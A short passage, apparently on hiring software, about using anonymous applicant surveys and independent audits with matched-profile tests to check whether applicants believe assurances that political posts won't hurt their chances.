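An employer can find out whether applicants believe its assurances by asking them in an anonymous survey how much they think a political post would hurt their chances. If the matched-profile test shows no penalty but applicants still expect to lose 10 points, further changes to the software won't help. An independent auditor might persuade some of them by repeating the test and publishing the method.
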